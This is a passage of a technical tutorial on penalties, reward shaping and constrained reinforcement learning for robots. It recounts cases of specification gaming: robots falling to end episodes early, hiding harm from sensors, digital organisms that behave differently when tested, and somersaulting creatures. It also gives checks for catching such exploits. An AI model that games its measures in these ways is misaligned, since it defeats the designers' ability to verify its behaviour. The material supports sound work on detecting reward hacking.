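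### A parking robot and eight crash penalties

Wahby and Hamann (2015), in *On the Tradeoff Between Hardware Protection and Optimization Success*, measured how a penalty's weight affects both harm and performance. Their LegoBot was a small Lego car with a distance sensor on each side and a Raspberry Pi computer. It had to reverse into a parking space twice its length. A neural network turned the four distance readings into one of seven steering angles and a command to drive or stop. An evolutionary algorithm could change the network's connections as well as their strengths.

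Each trial lasted 75 steps of 0.06 seconds, or 4.5 seconds. Wahby and Hamann added up an error, E, from these parts:

- a charge at each step for being too far from the obstacles on the right
- 0.2 for each step with the motor stopped
- twice the final distances to the front, right and back, in metres
- a charge for stopping off-centre in the space
- the crash penalty, if the robot hit anything

The fitness was (Emax − E)², with Emax set to 6, the largest expected error, so a perfect trial scored 36. Because of the squaring, the same reduction in error raises fitness more for a good controller than for a bad one. Cutting the error from 2 to 1 raises fitness by 9 points, from 16 to 25, but cutting it from 5 to 4 raises it by only 3. A crash penalty of 1 added to the error therefore lowers fitness more for a good parker than for a bad one.

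The formula also has a flaw when errors are large, because the square rises again once E passes 6. A robot that kept its motor off for all 75 steps would have an error of at least 15 and a fitness of at least 81, more than twice the score for perfect parking. The fitness values that Wahby and Hamann plot are far lower, so their program presumably capped the error, although they don't mention a cap.

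The simulations used crash penalties of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1, 2 and 3, with 50 evolutionary runs per penalty. Each run had 60 generations of 30 controllers, or 1,800 trials. The 400 runs took 37.5 days of computing.

As the penalty rose to 1, the number of collisions per run fell roughly linearly, and the best controllers still scored well. Penalties of 2 and 3 reduced collisions further but lowered the fitness of the best final controllers. Wahby and Hamann conclude that the designer has to balance protecting the hardware against succeeding at the task. They add that even the penalties that left performance intact could allow over 400 collisions per run, or a collision in more than one trial in five, which may be too many for a fragile robot.

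A crash also ended the trial, so the robot collected no further charges for stopping or for its distance from the wall. In these simulations the robot could only reverse or stop. If it reached the space with ten steps to spare and waited there, it paid 10 × 0.2, or 2 points. If it rolled on into the obstacle behind, it paid only the crash penalty. At six of the eight settings that was the cheaper choice, unless the robot could time its arrival for the last step. The crash penalty's real weight was therefore smaller than its nominal one, by an amount that depended on when the crash happened. (The floor under Bohlinger and Peters' reward guards against a similar exploit.)

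### Worse parking or just a bigger deduction?

Wahby and Hamann interpret the lower fitness at high penalties as worse behaviour. Some of the drop could be arithmetic, as with gait B, whose score fell while the gait stayed the same. Suppose a controller parks with an error of 2 and touches a wall on the last step. For the same driving, its fitness is 16 with no crash penalty, 9 with a penalty of 1, 4 with a penalty of 2 and 1 with a penalty of 3. If it doesn't touch the wall, its fitness is 16 whatever the penalty. The size of the arithmetical effect therefore depends on how many of the best controllers crashed, which Wahby and Hamann don't report.

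Wahby and Hamann's results suggest that arithmetic isn't the main explanation. If most of the best controllers had been crashing, a penalty of 1 would already have cut their fitness heavily, yet Wahby and Hamann describe the controllers at that setting as high in quality. Heavier penalties should make crashing less common among the best controllers, so arithmetic should explain less as the penalty rises.

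A real decline could occur because evolution improves controllers in small steps. An early controller might reverse into the space and hit the far end, with an error of 2 plus the crash penalty, while another stays out in the open with an error of 4. If the penalty is below 2, selection keeps the controller that crashes, which may need only a small mutation to park properly, but if the penalty is above 2, selection keeps the one that stays away. This is the same jump as the one from gait B to gait C, except that it happens during the search and can remove the ancestors of a good controller.

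Some controllers evolved under low penalties may also have had high fitness partly because crashes cut their trials short. If so, a higher penalty would have removed an advantage unrelated to good parking.

Wahby and Hamann could have separated these effects by running the best controller from each of the 400 runs again and recording how far it stopped from the centre of the space and whether it hit anything. This would have taken half an hour at 4.5 seconds per trial.

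### Searching for the whole trade-off

A designer can also leave the weight out and search for the trade-off front. The optimiser scores each objective separately and returns a collection of controllers, from which the designer picks one. Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) did this in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations*, using a physical 5.5-kilogram four-legged robot that could change the length of its legs. The two objectives were speed and stability, with stability measured by how much the body's acceleration and orientation varied during a walk.

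They used NSGA-II, a common algorithm for this kind of search. It gives the top rank to every candidate that no other candidate beats on both objectives, sets those aside, and repeats the process to rank the rest. Among candidates of equal rank, it first selects those whose results differ most from their neighbours', which keeps the collection spread out. Among the invented gaits, A, B, C and D would share the top rank, so D would survive. Changing the units of damage would not change the ranks, because they depend only on which of two values is larger.

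Each run had eight generations of eight candidates, so three runs took 192 trials of up to a minute each. The algorithm adjusted eight features of the gait, such as step length and frequency, and two leg lengths. Nygaard and colleagues ran the experiment at the motors' best voltage, 14.8 volts, and again at 12 volts, which cut the motors' speed and torque by about a fifth. They then tested five gaits evolved at 14.8 volts, each ten times at both voltages. The table gives the averages, with speed in metres per minute. It reverses the sign of the stability score, so lower is steadier.

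| Gait | Speed at 14.8 V | Instability at 14.8 V | Speed at 12 V | Instability at 12 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 0.16 | 2.62 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 5.54 | 0.22 | 4.54 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 7.15 | 0.26 | 4.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 8.96 | 0.26 | 5.59 | 0.30 |

A weighted sum would be a poor way to choose among these gaits. Suppose the score were speed − λ × instability, and the robot could also stand still, with zero speed and zero instability. At 14.8 volts, gait 5 would score highest for λ up to about 34, and standing still would score highest above that, so no weight would select gaits 1 to 4. Even if standing still were not an option, no weight would select gait 3. Yet gait 3 is a sensible choice for someone who wants a fairly fast robot that shakes less than it does in its fastest gait.

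Having several gaits also helps when conditions change. At the lower voltage, gait 5 lost 38 percent of its speed and became less steady, while gait 2 lost 6.5 percent and became slightly steadier. Nygaard and colleagues suggest choosing the steadier gaits for unfamiliar conditions. A designer who had trained only one controller, with one weight, would have had to train again to get a different gait.

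The stability score still contains a weight, because it adds 0.02 times the variation in acceleration to the variation in orientation. Nygaard and colleagues chose that factor so that the two would count equally, and someone more worried about jolts than about tilting would choose a larger one. To prevent the damage the robot could do to itself at higher speeds, they used a limit instead of a third objective, capping the product of step length and frequency at 10 metres per minute.

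The method gets harder to use as objectives are added. If two controllers score at random, independently on each objective, the chance that the first beats the second on every objective is 1/2 for one objective, 1/4 for two and about 1 in 1,000 for ten. With ten objectives, hardly any controller beats another on all of them, so the ranking provides very little basis for selection during evolution. A reward table with 19 penalties therefore has to be grouped into a few objectives first, and combining the penalties within each group requires weights.

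### What the designer has to supply

To fix a weight before training, the designer must decide how much task performance to give up for a given reduction in harm. Designers rarely know this, for example how many centimetres per second to give up to spare a gearbox one newton-metre, so in practice they train with several weights and compare the results. The highest-scoring behaviour can stay the same over a wide range of weights, so it helps to space them by a roughly constant factor. In the invented example, weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 would produce gaits A, A, B, B and C, so five training runs would show that the gait changes between 0.3 and 1 and again between 3 and 10. Tuning many terms takes many more runs. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, cite a robot with 11 separately chosen weights and an estimate that adjusting one such setting may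 take four extra training runs. Adjusting each weight once would then take 44 extra runs.

Searching for the Pareto front lets the designer decide after seeing how each option trades one objective against another. It still requires a separate measurement of every objective, enough trials to fill out the front, and someone willing to choose. That person can compare gaits 2 and 3 by watching them, which is easier than judging whether the penalty weight λ should be 30 or 60.

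In the method that Abdolmaleki and colleagues propose, the designer sets how strongly each objective may influence each update of the controller, measured by how much it changes the controller's choice of actions. The relative sizes of these settings express the designer's priorities and don't depend on the units of the objectives. When the researchers made the energy penalty ten times larger for a simulated running humanoid, controllers trained with the new method still ran well, while those trained with weighted sums no longer did. On tasks with a robot hand, where the harm was hitting objects at speed, a very strong preference for avoiding it still produced a hand that didn't move. To map the best trade-offs between objectives, the researchers had to repeat the training with many settings, which they acknowledge takes a lot of computation.

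### Harm during training

Wahby and Hamann's figure of 400 collisions covers a whole evolutionary run, and most of the controllers that caused them were not the final one. A run can include hundreds of crashes and still end with a controller that parks cleanly. Those crashes are harmless in simulation, where only the final controller matters, but they do real damage on a physical robot. A penalty can do little to prevent the early crashes, because it lowers a trial's score only after the harm has happened.

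Wahby and Hamann also evolved controllers on the physical LegoBot. With a crash penalty of 0.4, runs of 150 trials averaged 81 collisions when the parking space was long and 88 when it was shorter. For the harder task of entering the short space forwards, they raised the penalty to 1 and doubled the number of generations. Those runs averaged 144 collisions in 300 trials. Wahby and Hamann consider about one collision per two trials a good result, because the first controllers are random and the penalty takes several generations to have an effect. The robot survived partly because its motor switched off at each collision.

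Searching for a front doesn't avoid this problem. Nygaard and colleagues' robot needed human help every one to five minutes because it had fallen or got too close to the edge of the test area. The algorithm is also designed to keep fast, unsteady gaits in the population, since they form one end of the front.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) makes two objections to fixed weights. First, a designer has to run the optimiser to find out which weight will meet a given safety requirement. Second, even if a weight produces a safe final controller, it doesn't account for harm during training. The paper recommends reporting the final controller's average harm per episode separately from the cost rate, which is the total harm during training divided by the number of time steps. *SHAPO* (2026) expresses the same distinction in symbols. If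 J(πᵢ) is the expected harm from the i-th controller during training, a safety limit normally applies to J(π_last), while the harm done by training is proportional to the sum of J(πᵢ) over all the controllers.

The two measures can easily conflict. Suppose a robot trains for a million steps in episodes of 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 units of harm per episode. It causes 0.1 units per step for the first 200,000 steps and 0.01 after that. The final controller causes 10 units per episode, which is within the limit, but training as a whole caused 28,000 units, or 28 per episode, which exceeds it. If training continued to ten million steps, the average would fall to 11.8 per episode, while the total harm would rise to 118,000 units. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a long run can average away a bad start, so a designer who is paying for repairs should also look at the total.

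A well-chosen fixed weight can keep both kinds of harm low, at a price. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong trained a simulated 60-kilogram four-legged robot to walk, and counted a violation whenever its body tilted more than about 10 degrees. With a reward for speed alone, it reached 0.6 metres per second but tilted by over 30 degrees during training. With a tuned fixed penalty on tilting, it had three violations in 25,000 time steps and reached about 0.3 metres per second. (Their own method, which adjusts the weights during training, reached 0.6 with one violation in 50,000 steps.)

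The results for the tuned penalty don't include the search for its weight. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong used a grid search, training with a range of candidate values and keeping a good one. The rejected values did no harm in simulation, but on hardware each would have required another training run, with its own falls. If every run on the LegoBot caused 81 collisions, comparing eight crash penalties would cause about 650 collisions, even with a single run for each. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) is stricter about learning on physical machines and requires exploration to pause when no available trial can be expected to continue safely.

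## Checking whether a penalty can itself be gamed

A penalty with a well-chosen weight can still fail, because a controller can lower the measured harm without lowering the actual harm. For example, it can end the episode before the penalties add up, or cause damage where no sensor detects it. If the designer then corrects the score, the correction may reward another unwanted behaviour.

### Ending the episode early

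Suppose a walking robot loses 0.1 points per step for energy use and has 100 steps left, so it will lose 10 points if it carries on. If a fall ends the episode, the robot can avoid this loss by falling at once, so the optimiser selects controllers that fall. Discounting makes little difference, since with γ at 0.99 the robot would still lose 6.3 points by carrying on.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) shows how a controller can avoid further penalties by ending an episode early. The controller used a motor to balance an upright pendulum. Its penalty at each step was the square of the pendulum's angle plus the square of the motor's torque. The torque was the angle multiplied by an adjustable number, θ. The best value of θ was about −0.1, which pushes gently against any lean. When the researchers ended episodes if the pendulum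 reached an angle of 2 radians, a false optimum appeared at θ = 0.5. At that value the motor pushes the pendulum over, which ends the episode and stops the penalties from adding up. An optimiser that starts nearby can settle on this value and never find the best one.

Designers still have good reasons to end episodes early. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy human movements, notes that without early endings, data from the start of training would mostly show characters struggling on the ground. The pendulum's 2-radian limit also removed a different false optimum, in which the pendulum hung straight down and the motor did nothing.

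This exploit appears in the training record as a rising score and a falling episode length. Length alone can mislead, because an episode may also be short when the agent succeeds quickly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared reward schemes in several simulated tasks. In one task that could end in more than one way, agents with only negative rewards had shorter episodes than agents with mixed rewards, but succeeded less often. The designer should therefore log why each episode ended as well as its length.

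### Survival bonuses and charges for falling

The usual fix is a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step the robot stays upright, which has to exceed the penalties for a typical step. With a bonus of 0.15, the robot in the example gains 5 points by carrying on for 100 steps, so falling no longer improves its score. *HuMBLE* (2026), on human-like walking, includes a constant survival reward for this purpose.

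A bonus can also be too large. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, then tested all the controllers without the bonus. The walker trained with a bonus of 1 did best. The one trained with no bonus had trouble discovering a basic gait, and with a bonus of 5, training favoured collecting the bonus at the expense of the other terms. In standard benchmarks the bonus can make up much of the score. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) puts it at 1,000 points over a full episode for two simple walking machines and 5,000 for a humanoid. The humanoid can collect all 5,000 by staying up without taking a step, so the designer should subtract the bonus before using the score to measure walking.

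If reaching the goal ends the episode, a survival bonus rewards delay. Suppose the robot nets 0.05 points per step and gets 3 points for finishing. With 100 steps left, waiting until almost the end earns nearly 5 points more than finishing now. In the imitation experiments, agents with only positive rewards ran to the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) therefore used negative rewards for a landing task, where an ended episode generally meant success.

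A penalty for falling avoids this problem because it doesn't affect successful endings. It has to exceed the other penalties that the robot would avoid by falling, which total 10 points in the example. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a similar rule for agents that travel between goals. It finds the shortest safe route between each pair of places and sets the penalty multiplier above the number of steps in the longest of these routes. This ensures that the proofs hold, but a smaller multiplier often works in practice. An enormous penalty is a poor choice because the robot may then stand still, as in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), where controllers trained from scratch on the hardest terrain tended to halt before an obstacle.

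Controllers can also exploit an episode's time limit without falling. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) gave a legged robot its main reward for being at a target when the episode ended, and penalised it throughout, more heavily when it walked. The robot learned to wait and then run to the target at the last moment, because discounting shrinks late penalties. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a 10-point penalty 300 steps away counts as 0.5. At 0.999 it counts as 7.4, so a higher γ weakens the incentive to wait. The paper also warns of controllers that jump or lean towards the target just before time runs out. These moves would make a physical robot hit the ground, but the simulation resets before the crash.

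### What clipping hides

Designers can also clip each step's total reward at zero, as Bohlinger and Peters do, so that carrying on never scores less than stopping. LeggedGym-Ex, a framework for training legged robots, has a positive-rewards-only setting that is on by default, so designers who use it may be clipping rewards without deciding to.

In Bohlinger and Peters' experiments, an episode lasts up to 20 seconds. With the penalties at full strength, a robot that follows its commands perfectly and incurs no penalties would earn 62 points. Bohlinger and Peters add a survival bonus after clipping, so a robot whose penalties cancel all its other rewards would still earn 1 point and would gain nothing by falling.

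Clipping also affects how the optimiser spreads harm over time, because harm beyond the floor does not lower the score any further. Suppose a robot earns 3 points per step for following its commands and incurs 20 points of penalties over ten steps.

| How the penalties arrive | Score without clipping | Score with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points on every step | 10 | 10 |
| 20 points on one step | 10 | 27 |

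The two patterns score the same without clipping, but with clipping the robot scores far better by concentrating the harm in one violent step than by spreading it out. Concentrated harm may be worse for a gearbox, which can survive a steady light load but not a hard blow.

When the total reward is clipped at zero, the logged reward doesn't show how far the penalties would have pushed it below zero. A designer who clips should also log the unclipped total and the share of steps at the floor. If that share is high, the designer should either reduce the penalty weights or move the most serious penalty outside the clip, with a survival bonus large enough to balance it.

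Clipping can also weaken a penalty for falling. If the designer subtracts 10 points for a fall before negative scores are clipped to zero, and the robot would have earned 3 points on that step, the fall lowers its score by only 3. Programs also differ in how they score the last step. In the experiments in *SafeExplorer* (2026), a simulated four-legged Go1 robot earns zero on the step that ends the episode, while the Ant, another four-legged robot, still receives its survival bonus of 1.

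Hämäläinen and colleagues recommend a smoother alternative that turns each cost c into a reward of exp(−c). This reward always lies between 0 and 1, so the designer doesn't have to tune a bonus, but learning was slower in their pendulum tests. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) uses the same form so that breaking a hard limit can't reduce the penalties still to come. However, the exponential adds little penalty for further harm once the cost is already high. Raising a cost from 4 to 9 lowers the reward by only 0.018, while raising it from 0 to 1 lowers it by 0.63.

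### Avoiding the sensor

Designers often have only an imperfect measure of what they want, as Amodei and colleagues point out, and this applies to harm as well. If a robot causes h collisions and its sensors register a share p of them, the expected penalty is

λph

where λ is the penalty weight. Halving p lowers the penalty exactly as much as halving h, and it may be much easier. A robot that hits 4 things while driving forwards, with every hit registered, loses 20 points at 5 points per hit. If it drives backwards, hits 10 things and registers only one, it loses 5.

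In a popular story, someone penalises a robot vacuum cleaner for pressing its bumpers, and it learns to drive in reverse because the bumpers are all at the front. The story has no published experiment behind it, so it illustrates how a penalty can be gamed but is poor evidence that this happens in practice. Floreano and Keller's maze robots evolved the opposite habit, driving with their better-sensed side in front, which kept them out of corners. A robot benefits from leading with its poorly sensed side only if the collisions it fails to register don't interfere with its task.

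*Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot scraped its calves on the ground when walking backwards in earlier training attempts, and the developers added penalties for contact at the thighs and calves. The case shows that harm can occur on a part that no penalty covers, but not that the optimiser moved the contact there to avoid a penalty, since the robot walked backwards to follow its speed commands.

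The best evidence that a penalty can be gamed comes from outside robotics. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by their co-author Charles Ofria on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates in the main population stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared, so they passed the test but still copied themselves quickly in the main population.

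Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but organisms evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

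Software can avoid a measurement in simple ways. Feldt's aircraft brake controllers produced forces so large that the computer stored them as zero. Programs evolved under a limit on processor time met it by sleeping forever.

In each of these cases, the measured harm stays low while some other sign of it does not. Ofria noticed the discrepancy because he could also see the copying rates in the main population. In simulation, a designer can log every contact between the robot and its surroundings, including those where the physical robot has no sensor, and compare the log with the contacts the penalty counts. The simplest fix is to base the penalty on the full log during training. On a physical robot, a sudden rise in motor current or a jolt measured by an accelerometer can reveal a collision that the bumpers missed.

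### Repairs that reward something new

Peter Krcah encountered a new exploit after he repaired the score for his jumping creatures. He is a co-author of the collection, so the account is first-hand. His original score was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, so a creature could score well just by being tall. Typical creatures stood about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, such a creature scores about 14.5, while a motionless tower 30 centimetres tall scores 15. Some runs did produce static towers.

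To exclude the towers, Krcah changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground. A static tower then scored almost nothing, but some extremely tall creatures scored nearly ten times higher. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were somersaulting instead of jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the somersault swung the foot high into the air.

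The somersault scores so well because a pole that turns upside down lifts its foot by roughly its own length. A 70-centimetre pole therefore scores about ten times as much as a creature that jumps and lifts its lowest block by 7 centimetres. Both scores rewarded long bodies, and the repair only changed what a long body had to do to score well. A better score might use the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment. A tower would then score zero, and a somersaulting pole would score very little because some part of the pole stays near the ground.

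The sudden improvement during training was a clue, but the numbers alone looked like a success, and Krcah had to watch the creatures to discover the exploit. A designer could also log body height alongside the score, since a quantity that rises sharply after a repair may explain the gain.

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) describes a fix that only partly worked. An agent was trained to find dangerous situations by provoking collisions with a simulated mobile robot, and its reward added up the risk at every step. It learned to create medium-risk situations repeatedly without causing a collision. For example, if each such step earned 0.3, fifty of them would earn 15, far more than a collision that earned 1 and ended the run. The researchers added a rule that ended the episode if the agent stayed in the robot's laser-scanner zone too long, which reduced the behaviour but didn't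 eliminate it. They then replaced the sum with the single highest risk in the episode and found no further cases. The exploit had also been visible in the computing time, because the same number of episodes took longer to simulate.

Taking the maximum wouldn't suit every penalty. If a robot is penalised only for its hardest knock, nine more knocks of the same strength add nothing to the penalty.

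### Shaping rewards that leave the best controller unchanged

Rewards for intermediate progress often create new exploits. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In Klassen's simplified version, every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each move towards it earns a bonus of 3. A move forward therefore gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the pair gains 1 point. A controller can repeat this indefinitely, so with no discounting and no time limit it scores more by never reaching the goal.

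Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give such guidance without changing which controller is best. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure closeness to the goal. A move from s to the next state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the potentials along the route are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now carries an extra penalty of 3. Going forward and back gives a total of 2 − 4 = −2, which is just the ordinary penalty for two moves.

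The same cancellation happens on any path. Over three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. If the potential is zero where the episode stops, the total added reward is −Φ(s₀). Every controller that starts in s₀ receives this same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of added reward for transitions preserves the best controller in every environment.

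The potential must be zero at the end of an episode if episodes can stop in several places. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ at 0.9, entering the first gives a total of 900 and entering the second gives 109, so the shaping favours the state with no reward. Grześ avoids this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. For a walking robot, that includes falls. If the potential measures forward progress and the program doesn't set it to zero after a fall, the robot gets extra reward for diving forwards at the end.

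Potential-based shaping preserves the order of all controllers' total scores, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, so it can't deter a harmful strategy that already scores highest. In the gridworld of Leike and colleagues, pushing the box into a corner scored 45 and the careful detour scored 43. Suppose a designer gives every state with the box in a corner a potential of −10 and every other state a potential of zero, with no discounting. The agent loses 10 points when the box enters the corner and gets them back when the episode ends, so the harmful route still scores 45. To make the detour score higher, the designer needs an ordinary penalty of more than 2 points that the agent doesn't get back.

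Shaping still helps a robot learn a task whose score is already right. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only a marginal gain in learning speed on a simulated running humanoid. But the potential-based terms were much less sensitive to changes of scale than ordinary ones, which makes them easier to tune.

### Checks before a long training run

A designer can test a new penalty in a few hours, using the complete score with all its bonuses and clipping.

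1. Score the crude harmful and gentle controllers again, along with one that falls at once and one that stands still. If the gentle controller doesn't win, adjust the score before training.
2. Cause the harm on purpose. Push every part of the machine into an obstacle, from several directions and at speeds well above the expected ones. The penalty should register every contact and keep rising with the force.
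3. Train briefly on the penalty alone. *RLVP* (2026) found that agents trained this way stopped completing their tasks on every run, so it is no way to produce a final controller. It does reveal the easiest escape from the penalty. If the robot stands still, the task reward may be enough to get it moving, but if it throws itself down or turns its sensors away, the penalty needs repair.
4. Repeat the short trial optimisation after every change to the score, and watch the winners closely if the results suddenly improve.

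A short run can miss exploits that take longer to evolve. Ofria's organisms appeared to obey his rule at first, and only the copying rates in the main population later showed that they had evolved a way around it. Throughout the long run, the log should therefore include the independent measure of harm, the unclipped score and why each episode ended.

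## Using hard limits instead of penalties

A controller trained with a penalty will still cause harm if doing so earns more reward than the penalty takes away. Designers often know the limit they want better than the size of penalty needed to enforce it. For example, a motor's data sheet gives a maximum torque. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets the limit and the training program works out the size of the penalty. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking controllers for several legged robots this way and had only one reward coefficient left to tune.

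### Stating the limit

The constrained problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b

where π is the controller, J_R its expected reward, J_C its expected cost and b the limit. The cost measures a harm, such as energy use or collisions. If there are several harms, each has its own cost and its own limit.

The designer also has to decide how to combine the side effects at each step into the quantity being limited. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limited the discounted sum of energy use and the average asymmetry of the gait for a small walking humanoid. Discounting suits energy use, which is steady, but is risky for damage that comes late. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a limit of 1 would allow about 20 units of damage at step 300. An average counts every step equally, but a long gentle stretch can offset a short violent one.

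Another option is to limit how often a quantity exceeds a threshold. In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this for ANYmal-C, a simulated four-legged robot. They set the torque threshold at 75 newton-metres, below the 80 its joints could produce, and let the robot exceed it in at most 0.005 percent of samples. The lower threshold leaves a safety margin, but a torque of 76 newton-metres counts the same as one of 79.

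### A weight that adjusts itself

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns it back into a penalty problem with the score

L = J_R − λ(J_C − b)

For any fixed λ, this ranks controllers exactly as an ordinary penalty would, because λb is the same for all of them. The difference is that λ changes during training:

1. Start with a weight, often zero.
2. Improve the controller on the score with the current weight.
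3. Run the controller and measure its cost.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + α(J_C − b)), where α is a step size, and return to step 2.

The weight rises while the controller breaks the limit and falls while it has room to spare. (Huang and colleagues print the update with a minus sign in front of the step size. That would lower the weight while the limit is broken, so it is presumably a misprint.)

Suppose the designer of the robot with four gaits limits average damage to 0.3. With α at 0.1, and an optimiser that finds the best gait in every round, training goes like this:

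| Round | Weight λ | Best gait | Damage | Change in λ per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0 to 0.30 | A | 0.8 | +0.05 |
| 8–9 | 0.35 to 0.34 | B | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 0.33 | A | 0.8 | +0.05 |
| 11–15 | 0.38 to 0.34 | B | 0.2 | −0.01 |

Rounds 10 to 15 then repeat indefinitely. The robot uses gait A one sixth of the time and gait B the rest, so its average damage is exactly 0.3 and its average speed is 0.83. No other mixture of the four gaits is faster within the limit. The weight stays near 1/3, the value at which A and B score equally. This value is also the speed gained per unit increase in the limit, so raising the limit by 0.06 would make the robot faster by 0.02.

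But knowing the right weight isn't enough to find the right controller, because gait A, gait B and every mixture of them score the same at λ = 1/3. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in another place between them. Any fixed pair of weights either favours a controller that breaks a requirement or makes all controllers tie. If the weights keep changing, the robot meets both requirements on average over time, even if none of the controllers it uses along the way meets both.

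A designer therefore can't stop training at an arbitrary round and keep the controller from that round. With the four gaits, doing so would select gait A about one time in six. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the controller the weight as an extra input and keep updating the weight while the robot works. For the walking robot, it would be simpler to keep gait B, which meets the limit by itself and reduces speed by only 0.03.

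### Average limits and limits at every step

The limit of 0.3 on average damage still permits a gait that does 0.8 units of damage. If a short period of violent movement could break the robot, the designer needs a limit on the damage at every step. This rules out gait A, and the robot uses gait B at a speed of 0.8.

The two kinds of limit can also lead to quite different behaviour. With an average limit of 0.18, the robot would do best by using gait B nine tenths of the time and standing still for the rest, which gives an average speed of 0.72. With a limit of 0.18 at every step, gait B is not allowed, and the best option is gait D, the cautious walk that no penalty weight could make the best choice.

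A single weight works poorly for enforcing a limit at every step, because the danger depends on the situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains a network to supply the weight for each state. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), on motion planning for self-driving cars, explains that the ideal weight is zero in a safe state, finite on the edge of safety, and infinite where the car can no longer stay within the limit. In practice, the program treats any weight above a chosen threshold as infinite. If a single weight keeps rising while the quantity being limited stays the same, the limit may likewise be impossible to meet.

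### Raising the weight or switching goals

Methods that update the controller and the weight in turn are called primal-dual. Huang and colleagues used one on BRUCE, a humanoid 70 centimetres tall, and limited its motors to 60 joules over 24 seconds of slow walking, an average of 2.5 watts. In simulation, energy use settled at the limit and the robot stayed upright. They also tried fixed energy penalties with weights spanning several orders of magnitude. The low weights didn't reduce energy use enough, and the high ones made the robot fall. On the physical robot, the controller trained with the limit used less than half as much energy as the one trained with a fixed penalty.

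That comparison somewhat overstates the limit's advantage, because Huang and colleagues had to search for it too. They started from the energy use of the fixed-penalty controller and adjusted the limit step by step, which took around four hours, and each walking speed had its own limit. Still, someone choosing between limits of 60 and 70 joules knows what the numbers mean, unlike someone choosing between penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.02.

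Primal-dual methods react late because the weight rises only after the controller has broken the limit, and the controller then needs time to respond. In one of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' runs, the controller changed its behaviour about 8,000 trials after the weight had passed the value that should have triggered the change. Ding and colleagues reduce the resulting swings by including in the weight update a term proportional to the latest change in cost, so the weight rises faster when the cost is going up. They also penalise the square of any excess over the limit.

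The researchers' limits did not reduce the ANYmal-C robot's performance. With the limits, the share of samples in which its joints strayed too far from their normal positions fell from 8.3 to 0.84 percent, and its reward rose from 27.2 to 27.6. But when the researchers tightened the torque limit from 0.005 to 0.001 percent of samples, training sometimes ended with a limit broken.

A different method, constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), has no penalty weight to adjust. While the controller is within its limits, training improves the reward. When the controller breaks a limit, training ignores the reward and only reduces the violation. Reported results conflict. Huang and colleagues found that the method met their limits but that training was unstable, probably because the goal kept changing. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong recorded no violations in 25,000 time steps, but they cite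 an earlier study in which a four-legged robot trained the same way had around 960 violations per 1,000 episodes. The robots, limits and training procedures all differed, so good results on one robot are weak evidence that the method will work on another.

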